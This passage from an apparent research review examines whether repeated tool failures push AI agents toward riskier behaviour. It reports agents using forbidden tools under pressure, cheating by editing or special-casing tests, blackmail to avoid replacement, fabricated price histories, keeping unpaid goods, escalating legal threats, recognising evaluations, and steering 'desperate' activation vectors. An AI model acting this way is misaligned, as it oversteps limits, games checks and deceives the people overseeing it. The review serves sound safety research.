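The resumed runs are also a rough test of whether earlier failures affect later work. No agent had completed a repair before its barrier lifted. Afterwards, agents completed 51 per cent of repairs with the monitor (111 of 217) and 47 per cent without it (39 of 83), compared with about half of unblocked repairs. In the 300 resumed runs, Chen and colleagues found no unsafe requests and only one agent that asked for help again without a new obstacle. The earlier failures were still in the history, but they did not noticeably harm later work.

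This is a weak test of windup, though, because the model had not escalated while blocked and so had no risky behaviour to carry over, and because only agents that had asked for help got a second chance. A stronger test would use Flash, keep the barrier in place for 10 steps in some runs and 60 in others, and then remove it whether or not the agent had asked for help. If windup occurs, Flash should be more likely to keep bypassing permissions after the longer block.

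The temporary faults in the main study test whether a very short block affects agents' behaviour after it ends. Agents with the basic tools completed about 61 per cent of repairs after one or two failed calls, the same as with no fault, and made no unsafe requests. These results don't show whether windup occurs after longer blocks.

### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a much clearer choice between safe and unsafe actions. The agent has a task in a simulated workplace and two tools for completing it. The instructions permit one tool, forbid the other, and describe the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error. The agent also learns that the error comes from the system behind the tool, so it has no reason to keep adjusting its request.

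The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which covers an agent's attempts to copy itself or gain resources. The dangerous tools are simulated. Each scenario has six versions with different kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the agent. In each run, the agent first gets up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 messages, each more urgent than the last and often from someone more senior, and gets up to 12 more turns after each message. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

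Across twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of runs without pressure and 46.9 per cent of runs with the full series of messages. The permitted tool fails in both conditions, so agents that used the forbidden tool without pressure either switched because of that failure or would have used the forbidden tool even if the permitted one had worked.

The difference between the two figures overstates the effect of pressure. A run with every pressure message can last 156 turns, compared with 12 without pressure, so the agent has up to thirteen times as many opportunities to switch and can collect many more failures. If a model has the same chance p of switching in each of the thirteen 12-turn periods, its chance of switching at some point is 1 − (1 − p)^13. The overall rate will be lower if p differs between scenarios, so the formula gives the highest rate that extra opportunities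 alone could produce.

| Model | No pressure | All messages | Ceiling from extra opportunities | Average pressure level at the switch | Average calls to the permitted tool before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
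| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | nearly 100% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash is above its ceiling. Either the messages or the growing number of failures must have raised its chance of switching during the run. For the other eleven, the totals alone don't show that the chance rose.

The timing suggests that new messages prompted agents to switch to the forbidden tool. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, more than 90 per cent of uses of that tool came immediately after a new message. If an agent used all 12 turns in each period and was equally likely to switch on any of them, only about 8 per cent of switches would come on the first turn. Across all models, agents that switched had called the permitted tool only 2.9 times on average, so most had seen few failures.

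GPT-4o did not take the riskier action until the pressure level reached 5.8 on average, yet it had called the permitted tool only 2.7 times by then. Its failures barely increased while the messages grew more urgent, so its behavior looks more like that of a proportional controller than an integral one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because earlier messages stay in the agent's history and their influence might accumulate.

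A neutral control like the one Wang and colleagues used could separate these explanations. Agents would face the same failing tool for the same number of turns and receive twelve neutral messages, such as a routine request to continue. If switching still became more likely from one period to the next, failure alone could explain the increase.

The experiment also made it hard for an agent to stop. An agent could declare that it was abandoning the task, as GPT-4o did at 52 per cent of pressure levels, but it then received the next, more urgent message. ImpasseBench's handover tool ends the run, so an agent doesn't have to repeat its decision to stop twelve more times.

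Models also used the forbidden tool more often when its name sounded harmless. When Sehwag and colleagues changed the name but kept the description and the warning, average use under full pressure rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, and o4-mini's use rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. Asked directly, the models said in more than 99 per cent of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool. They knew the rule, but how often they broke it depended on superficial features of the choice, such as the tool's name. The percentages will date quickly, since all twelve models come from 2025 or earlier.

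### Tests that no honest program can pass

Cheating on a test is a milder risk than using a forbidden tool, but it is easier to measure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. If the instructions say a function should return 4, a test might require 5. In a harder version, the tests require both values. The researchers tell the agent to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so any agent that passes the tests has cheated.

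GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the contradictory tasks built from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote programs that detected a test and returned the result needed to pass it.

To see whether failure encourages cheating, Zhong and colleagues compared runs with a single submission to runs in which agents could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. The average cheating rate across the models was 33 per cent in the single-submission runs and 38 per cent in the others. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail.

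Allowing ten submissions instead of one raised the share of runs with cheating only from 33 to 38 per cent. If every submission had carried the same independent 33 per cent chance of cheating, ten would have brought the total to 98 per cent. The 5-point rise means that only about 7 per cent of the runs that stayed honest with one submission turned to cheating when given more. Some models and tasks are probably much more prone to cheating than others, and the prone ones cheat at the first opportunity. If each rejection had made agents much more likely to cheat, there should have been more cheating in later submissions.

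In the software repairs, agents could read the tests and run them before submitting, so many had probably seen failures before their first official attempt. The comparison therefore measures the effect of more failures, not the effect of failure compared with none. Zhong and colleagues don't break the results down by attempt. Such a breakdown would be useful because Anthropic's "desperate" signal strengthened with each failure on an impossible programming task.

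Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. Harder tasks should produce more failed attempts, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if failure made agents more likely to cheat. The researchers suggest that an agent needs time to understand a difficult program even to cheat on it, so a limit on the number of turns may have hidden some of the effect of failure.

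Instructions affected the cheating rate far more than repeated failure did. On a separate set of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 per cent of the time with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The effect was smaller on the software repairs, where a stricter prompt reduced its cheating from 66 to 54 per cent.

For those repairs, giving agents a way to stop worked better. Zhong and colleagues told agents they could end the run at once by submitting a short phrase asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. As with the handover tool in ImpasseBench, agents that would otherwise have broken the rules often stopped when they had an accepted way to stop.

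The option to ask for help is useful only if the agent takes it. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 office and computing tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Some tasks leave out information or contain conflicting records. A simulated user can answer questions, but agents often guessed instead of asking. They also spent less than 7 per cent of their steps finding and correcting their own errors. A missing detail is less obvious than a refused edit, so an agent may not realise that it needs help.

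### Risk without a long block

An agent can do something harmful after an ordinary fault, such as a rate limit, without a long series of refusals. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Recovery gone too far* (Liwen Wang and others, November 2026), a study of "risky fallback", in which an agent responds to such a fault by switching to a substitute tool. Whether the substitute is safe depends on the circumstances. For example, overwriting the shared copy of a project might be harmless, or it might erase a colleague's work. Agents went beyond what the task allowed in 23 to 97 per cent of the risky scenarios.

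Those rates are much higher than ImpasseBench's 3.89 per cent, but they measure different things. Liwen Wang and others chose situations in which the obvious substitute was dangerous, so an agent could cause harm just by failing to check, whereas guessing a password is harder to do by accident. In a log, a careless choice after one fault and a deliberate attempt to get past a barrier may both look like escalating risk, though neither has to involve a gradual build-up. For risky fallback, Liwen Wang and others propose a monitor that holds back the substitute call once.

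Agents can be more honest after an outright denial than after a partial answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools, on a real file system that enforced its permissions. Agents mostly admitted failure after outright denials, but when a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a confident false answer in up to 38 per cent of runs. The result for denials agrees with ImpasseBench, where about 96 per cent of runs with a lasting barrier contained no unsafe request.

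## What builds up inside an agent as failures mount

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so a failed call doesn't change them the way it changes a Q-learning program's estimates. Anything that builds up must be in the text the model rereads at each step, in notes the agent has saved, or in the model's activations, the numbers it computes from that text.

A model's activations depend on the text it is given, so they don't store failures separately. If the scaffold deletes the failures from the history, the model computes its next activations without them. Saved notes can last much longer. Suppose an agent writes down that the payment tool is broken, and an engineer repairs the tool overnight. An agent that reads the note the next morning may still avoid the tool, even if none of its own calls has failed.

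Every failed call adds text, so the record of failure grows while a block lasts. Windup would also require this record to push the agent toward more effort or greater risk, which is much less certain.

### The effect of failures left in the history

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 20 turns for each task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and measured how much of the history consisted of failed calls and their error messages. The model succeeded in 40.1 per cent of runs with no failure text and in 6.7 per cent of runs where failures filled at least 40 per cent of the history. Between those extremes, success ranged from 11.7 to 16.7 per cent.

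These figures don't establish that the text does harm. Hard tasks cause more failed calls and are also less likely to end in success. Failure can also raise the share, because Wang and colleagues measured it at the end of each run. An agent that succeeds stops early, while one that is stuck keeps collecting errors until it runs out of turns.

The researchers isolated the effect of the text by adding one to three failed or neutral turns to the agent's history, a quarter of the way or halfway through a run, without changing anything in the simulated house. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

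| Turns inserted | Failures, at a quarter | Neutral text, at a quarter | Extra loss from failures | Failures, at half | Neutral text, at half | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Failures hurt performance more than neutral text did in every comparison, so their content matters. But the extra loss doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures. The total loss grows mainly because a longer history lowers performance whatever it contains. An integral would instead grow by a similar amount with each failure of the same size.

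When Wang and colleagues deleted the most recent failed turn from an agent's history, success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points. When they deleted two, it rose by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These figures come from different sets of runs, since only runs with at least two failures could lose two, so the larger gain isn't clear evidence that failures compound. Deletion also shortens the history, which helps in itself. The researchers concluded that agents should learn to make fewer failed calls, and developed a method to train them to do so.

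This experiment comes closest of these studies to testing carry-over. The inserted failures were in the past and the simulated house responded normally afterwards, yet the agents did worse. Poor performance carried over, but escalation may not have, because the success rate falls whether an agent makes frantic attempts or wanders aimlessly.

Past mistakes can also lead to new ones in work that involves no tools. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring ignored mistakes inherited from earlier totals. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, but models that reasoned before answering were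 not affected. Many current agents use reasoning models, so results from models that answer directly may overstate the effect on those agents.

In the ImpasseBench runs that resumed after a handover, the failures in their history did not noticeably harm later work, which also suggests that the effect can be small.

### Copying a failed call

A record of failure can also make an agent repeat the failed action. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan chose a call that would fail and measured how likely each model was to write it before the attempt, and again once the history contained the call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. After the failure, it ranged from 0.25 to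 0.88 across models.

Small models seem to repeat failed calls mostly because they copy text from their history, not because they misunderstand error messages. Gumaan tested this by following the same call with a neutral acknowledgement instead of an error. The call's presence in the history accounted for 83 per cent of the increase in the probability of repeating it. A system instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to that probability, and an error message that quoted the failed call raised it further.

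The effect also grew when the same call failed more than once, but by less each time. Gumaan measured it as the change in the natural logarithm of the call's probability. For the two models in this part of the study, the first failure added about 19 in the main test, the second added 3.3 and the third 0.7. Some levelling off is inevitable because a probability, unlike an unprotected integral, cannot exceed 1.

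Successful steps did little to weaken the effect. When Gumaan moved the failure earlier in the history, with successful calls after it, the measure fell by only 0.9. An agent might therefore still copy a bad call after its tools start working again, although Gumaan measured a probability and not behaviour after a repair.

Copying can keep an agent stuck, but it does not by itself lead to riskier actions. If anything, an agent that keeps copying a harmless call is less likely to try a dangerous one. The danger is greater once the agent has done something risky. For example, if the history contains a successful bypass of a permission check, the agent might repeat the bypass even after receiving the permission. Researchers could test this by planting a bypass in the history and then granting the permission.

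*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger tests of question answering. Accuracy fell by 10 to 42 per cent after one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62 per cent after five, so five mistakes did much less than five times the damage of one. When seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions, more than three quarters of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

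### When deleting the record makes things worse

Deleting failed calls from the history helped in ALFWorld, as we would expect if they do harm by staying there. But Gumaan found that deletion made repeated failures more common in a test where the model Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 tasks. With the ordinary history, 31 per cent of the model's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the scaffold deleted each failure before the next attempt, the figure rose to 80 per cent.

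The model always wrote its most probable next call, so the same history produced the same call. Deleting a failed call restored the history that had led to it, and the model made that call again. In ALFWorld, the researchers deleted failures at one point in the run, and the agent may have taken other steps since those failures, so the deletion may not have restored the earlier history. An agent that chose its calls with some randomness would also be less likely to fall into this loop.

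The record of a failed call can also help an agent stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested Llama-3.3-70B on errors that no further call could fix. With the history unchanged, the model correctly stopped in 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's original request, the model stopped in 2 per cent. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model always stopped.

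Much of this difference probably came from the position of the note. Across the six larger models in the study, removing the call but putting the note in a new message reduced correct next actions by only about 2 points. Still, a history of failure, unlike the heater's integral, contains evidence that an agent can use to stop. An engineer can reset the integral without losing information about the room, because the thermometer still gives its temperature, but resetting an agent's history may delete the only evidence that an approach doesn't work.

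### The "desperate" vector

A record of failures may change a model's activations in ways that make it more likely to take risks. Anthropic looked for patterns related to emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each of 171 emotions. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activations, or vector, characteristic of each emotion. In one check, the "afraid" vector became more active as the painkiller dose a user reported taking became higher and more dangerous.

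In one programming task, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would work only because of a pattern in the test data, and fell after the model cheated successfully.

A vector's rise before cheating could be a side effect rather than a cause, so the researchers also changed the vectors directly, a technique called steering. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it cheat less. With "desperate" strengthened, the model sometimes cheated without any sign of emotion in its text, so a monitor that looks for panicky language would miss those cases.

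But the vector is not simply a count of failures, because it also rose when the model noticed it was running short of text budget and, in a separate test, when the model had seven minutes to prevent its replacement by another system. An early version of the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in that test, and the vector returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails. Anthropic describes the emotion vectors as mainly "local", meaning they reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text instead of tracking the model's state over time. This makes the vector closer to a proportional term than an integral one.

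The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused Anthropic of equating human experience with technical functions. Anthropic says its results don't show whether the model feels anything. Windup does not depend on this, because a stored quantity can distort behaviour without being felt.

### A partial replication in open models

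In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar signal in three open models. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or examples of cheating. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call "task badness".

The researchers showed the models a failed test result and a sentence saying that the fix had now failed N times, with N from 1 to 20. The task badness signal rose with the number of failures up to about ten, then levelled off. Changing the number of seconds the test took had no comparable effect. The models didn't have to go through ten failed attempts for the signal to rise, since a single sentence reporting ten failures was enough.

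The clearest results come from Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. In runs where the model cheated, task badness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the overall size of the model's activations over the ten turns before it cheated. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 points. The rise predicted cheating moderately well. When a run with cheating was paired with one without, the cheating run had the larger rise in 77 per cent of pairs. The level alone predicted cheating poorly, since 73 per cent of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which others cheated.

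After the model tampered with the tests, the signal fell from a peak of 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent in the last three turns, close to its level on solvable tasks. It no longer reflected the earlier failures, which is strong evidence against carry-over in the signal itself. The heater's integral stays high when the room reaches its target, but this signal dropped after a success, even one obtained by cheating. Each run contained only one task, so the results don't show how the model would have behaved on a later task.

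The evidence was weaker in the other two models. In Gemma-4-31B, task badness rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench, but the difference between runs was smaller. It did not build up on a set of business tasks, where most cheating runs cheated after no more than one rejection. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated, so a monitor based on the signal in Qwen could give many false alarms in GPT-OSS.

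### What steering changes

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also steered Qwen on two impossible tasks. On the first, Qwen normally cheated in 97 per cent of runs. Subtracting task badness at 12.5 per cent of the size of the activations reduced cheating to 83 per cent, and subtracting twice as much reduced it to 39 per cent. On the second, Qwen normally cheated in 41 per cent of runs, and adding task badness at 12.5 per cent raised cheating to 75 per cent.

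These steering doses are much larger than the changes that occur naturally. The rise before cheating was 2.3 per cent of the activations' size, compared with 12.5 per cent for the smaller steering dose. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a natural rise would increase cheating on the second task by about 6 points instead of 34. This rough estimate from one task suggests that steering results overstate how strongly the signal drives behaviour in ordinary runs.

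Steering also moved effort and risk in opposite directions. When task badness was reduced by 25 per cent of the size of the activations, the model kept submitting honest repairs until it reached the limit in the runs where it didn't cheat. When task badness was increased by the same amount, the model gave up on honest repairs sooner and cheated. This pattern fits better with option exhaustion, since the signal seems to affect how soon the model decides that honest work is no longer worthwhile. A single drive that made the agent try harder would not produce this pattern.

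Subtracting still more stopped the cheating altogether, but because the model no longer recognized when it had failed. At 50 per cent, in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that its tests had passed, sometimes just after a message that they had failed.

A vector's label can also be a poor guide to its effects. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) steered a model while it worked on security challenges. Steering toward "calm" raised its score by 2.1 percentage points and steering toward "desperate" by 2.0, although the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. Researchers therefore can't assume that "desperate" steering will make a model reckless or that "calm" steering will make it restrained, and they have to measure the effects for each kind of task.

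### Distress and giving up

Some models also express growing distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and other questions and rejected every answer. Another model scored each response for frustration on a scale from 0 to 10. In conversations with seven neutral rejections, the average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. The rejections didn't become harsher, so the increase must have come from the conversation getting longer.

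More than 70 per cent of Gemma's eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher. Google's Gemini models also showed elevated distress, but fewer than 1 per cent of conversations with any model outside these two families reached that score. Training seems to explain much of the difference. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to distress before they were trained to be assistants. That training made Gemma more prone to it and the other two less so. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut Gemma's high-frustration responses from 35 to 0.3 per cent.

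Distress could reinforce itself, because the model reads each despairing answer before it writes the next one. To test whether models recover, Soligo and colleagues took highly distressed responses, cut off the last part and let several models continue them. No model recovered consistently. Even the retrained Gemma scored 5 or higher in 38 per cent of its continuations, although it rarely became distressed when it started from the beginning.

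This result may not be carry-over, because the models were continuing a response in the middle of an outburst, before anyone had accepted an answer or given them a new task. In a better test, researchers would reject a model's answers twice in some conversations and seven times in others, then accept one and ask an easy question. If frustration on the easy question were higher after seven rejections than after two, it would be carrying over. Researchers would still have to check whether it changed the model's actions as well as its tone.

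Distress often reduced effort. Gemma wrote that it was giving up, and Gemini Flash refused to respond to further messages that said only "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Agents can also abandon work without an outburst. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that the system's agents dropped a line of research after one negative result. After several agents had given up, the program that assigned their work began to treat further action as futile, and the system lost a night of computing time. This is an anecdote from one system, but it suggests that failures can accumulate across several agents and make all of them do less.

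### Where the likeness to an integrator breaks

The heater's controller has a fixed gain, so equal errors always add equal amounts to its integral, but failed calls don't have a fixed effect on an agent. In Gumaan's tests, the first failure mattered far more than the third. The same rejections led to distressed replies from Gemma and calm ones from most other models, so the effect an engineer measures in one model may differ in another.

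The agent's limit is also unknown. Engineers can clamp the heater's integral at 4 kilowatts because that is all the heater can deliver. Task badness levels off after about ten reported failures, but that plateau doesn't mark the point at which the agent becomes dangerous. Most of Qwen's honest runs passed the level at which other runs cheated, so a scaffold that interrupted the agent at that level would stop many honest runs.

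The most serious difference is that a larger integral always makes the heater's controller signal for more heat, whereas a longer record of failure may lead an agent to repeat a call, cheat, apologise or stop, depending on the model and the task. If half the agents in a group make more calls and the other half give up, the average number of calls may not change. Researchers therefore have to look at individual runs before concluding that failures have no effect.

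Agents are useful experimental subjects because researchers can edit their history. Researchers could do this in the proposed test, where a block lifts after 10 steps in some runs and 60 in others. In half of each group, the scaffold would replace the failed calls and the agent's comments on them with neutral text of the same length, and remove any saved notes about them. If agents behave more recklessly after the longer block only when the failures remain in the history, the record is the cause. If they do so even without the record, something else must be the cause, such as files they changed during the block.

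## Long simulations and reports from deployed agents

The longest blocked-task runs ended within 156 turns, which may be too few to show slow escalation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) let agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. Some agents escalated for months of simulated time over a delivery that had in fact arrived.

### A late delivery

Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered goods from suppliers by email and told a sub-agent to fill the machine. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. The agent could reread roughly the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history and save notes. If it wrote text without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission. The run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

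Nine models each did five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed. Most collapses began on the morning of the delivery date the supplier had estimated, when the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might come later that day. The sub-agent tried to stock the machine and reported an error. Checking the inventory again that evening would have solved the problem.

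In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku paid a supplier $272.50 and checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived. It concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, cutting its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. After 77 days of fees, Haiku demanded $30,926.50, made up of the refund, $154 in fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. After 124 days it put the damages at $54,520.50, an increase of $23,594, although the fees had cost it only another $94.

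Haiku also told its sub-agent to prepare a "nuclear" legal and media campaign. The sub-agent could not do this because it could only stock the machine, collect cash, set prices and count the goods inside. An agent with access to real courts or journalists could have done more harm with the same instructions.

Haiku's actions clearly became more severe, but its effort may not have increased, because it emailed the supplier daily throughout. A count of all its calls per day would settle this. The published excerpts are too unreliable for that, because the paper places the same email at both message 1,081 and message 1,460.

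### The feedback that failed

Haiku's feedback channel was working. The inventory check returned the correct answer at the time, and the simulation emails agents when their goods are available. Haiku's mistake was treating an old reading as current. This is similar to the wireless controller that keeps adding the same error to its integral after sensor readings stop arriving, except that Haiku could have checked the inventory again on any day and didn't.

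Haiku's escalation may not have worked like windup, even though its emails contained a running total of days and fees, because its finances were also getting worse. If it made no other purchases or sales, it had $73.50 left after 77 days, enough for another 36 days of fees. An agent that responded only to how close it was to bankruptcy, with no memory of earlier failures, would also have become more extreme. Haiku may also have imitated demand letters, which people usually write with shorter deadlines and harsher threats each time.

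In one variation, Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, and with it the growing loss, for a different model, GPT-4o mini. It sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Nobody tried the same change on Haiku.

The shortest Sonnet run is closer to a case of feedback going silent. Sonnet also failed to stock its machine after misjudging a delivery, and it wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, and by message 193 it was writing to an imaginary executive team to complain that no other channel had responded. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported unauthorised charges, and at message 359, having lost $24 by its own count, it addressed a report of "cyber financial crime" to the FBI.

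Sonnet wrote to more senior recipients and made more serious accusations while nobody answered, as one would expect if silence causes escalation. However, Sonnet also thought it was facing a deadline, and PropensityBench found that agents often chose the forbidden tool right after a new message that raised the pressure. A single run can't separate the effect of the silence from that of the imagined deadline. After the report to the FBI, Sonnet refused to do anything more, and the scaffold kept prompting it to continue for almost 700 messages.

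Other models reacted differently to much the same mistake.

| Model | What it did after misjudging a delivery | How the run continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sent a supplier daily threats | Demands grew until its money ran out |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrote to executives, then to the FBI | Refused to work |
| o3-mini | Looked for someone who could fix the problem | Made no valid tool call for about 1,300 messages |
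| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Despaired, with about half its money left | Gave up |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Declared that the business had failed | Recovered and sold goods |

The o3-mini run lost feedback in a different way. The model began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so no tool ran and no result came back. It received only the standard reminder to use its tools, which did not explain the mistake. It answered with nearly the same sentence each time and did not try harder or take more risks. Copying from its own history, as in Gumaan's tests of small models, would explain this better than windup would.

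Gemini 2.0 Flash provides the only hint about carry-over. It had given up by message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, asked the sub-agent to try again, and made some sales. Its long record of failure did not stop it from returning to normal work once it understood the correct information. But it had not escalated earlier, so there was no extreme behaviour to carry over. A better test would interrupt Haiku on day 77 with an inventory report showing the goods, and see whether the threats stopped.

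Across all the models, agents usually did less as a run went on, with daily tool use falling most clearly for o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Part of that decline comes from runs that had already ended, but o3-mini also spent long stretches doing almost nothing. Haiku's emails are memorable partly because Backlund and Petersson chose them as their clearest and most worrying example.

### Newer models in harder shops

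These models are all old now, and their successors rarely seem to break down like this. Backlund and Petersson's company runs a harder version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, so agents face worse versions of the problem that led to Haiku's breakdown.

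| Model | Growth of the starting $500 | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 31 times | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | about 29 times | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 22 times | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | about 21 times | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 18 times | $9,235 |

Although an average could hide an occasional collapse, the published margin of $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra rules out a total one. If one of its runs had ended with nothing, the margin would have been more than twice as large, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. A shorter spell of threats or pointless emails in a profitable run would not show up in these figures. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes the general point that final results reveal little about why agents fail.

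The newer models still misbehave, but they do so while business is going well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. Conduct also doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as better behaved than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward their behavior.

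Researchers who look for harmful acts after failures therefore need to know how often the same agent commits them when nothing has failed. If GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for just after a delivery problem, a reader might blame the problem, although the model may do the same in weeks without one.

Newer models may also recognise the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was being evaluated and recalled details from the original paper. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a set-up. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. If a model suspects that a bankruptcy is staged, its calm behaviour is poor evidence of how it would react to a real one.

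Andon Labs has since moved to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents choose and run their own online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It made no sales but spent only $65 per business on advertising.

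Astra never made a sale, and it did not spend much of its remaining money trying to find customers. The test is only modest evidence against escalation, because it lasted 77 hours and its rules forbade unsolicited messages, the obvious way for a struggling business to try harder.

### Agents with no task

The vending agents always had a goal they were failing to meet. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested agents without one. Szeider ran six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times each, with instructions that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each cycle after the first started from the agent's closing note in the previous one.

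Seven of the 18 agents invented projects, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. None asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue past the end of its session. Average messages to the operator ranged from 0.7 per run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

A controller without a target has no error to add up, so windup cannot occur. But the agents set themselves targets, and some of those met obstacles. One o3 agent designed an algorithm and wrote a program to test it, but had no way to run code. It reasoned through the program instead, found four bugs and planned to fix them. A Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong, so it chose an easier prediction for its next experiment. The agents could change these goals when they became hard to reach because nobody had assigned them. Haiku had been assigned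 the job of keeping a vending machine stocked, so it could not decide that the machine no longer needed stock.

The study suggests that quiet alone does not make agents escalate when nothing is at stake. The evidence is limited because the operator answered messages and the agents had no tools that could do harm. The ten cycles also gave the agents much less time than Vending-Bench did. Separating the effect of silence from that of an unmet goal would require four groups in the same scaffold: agents with and without an assigned goal, each with an operator who answers or one who never does.

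### The accounting agent

The best-known candidate for windup outside the laboratory is an agent that a financial company used to reconcile errors in its accounts. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes how the agent came across a corrupted null value, an entry that should have been a valid blank. It called a formatting tool, which failed, and then repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to outside software, ran up about $50,000 in charges, and disrupted live business transactions.

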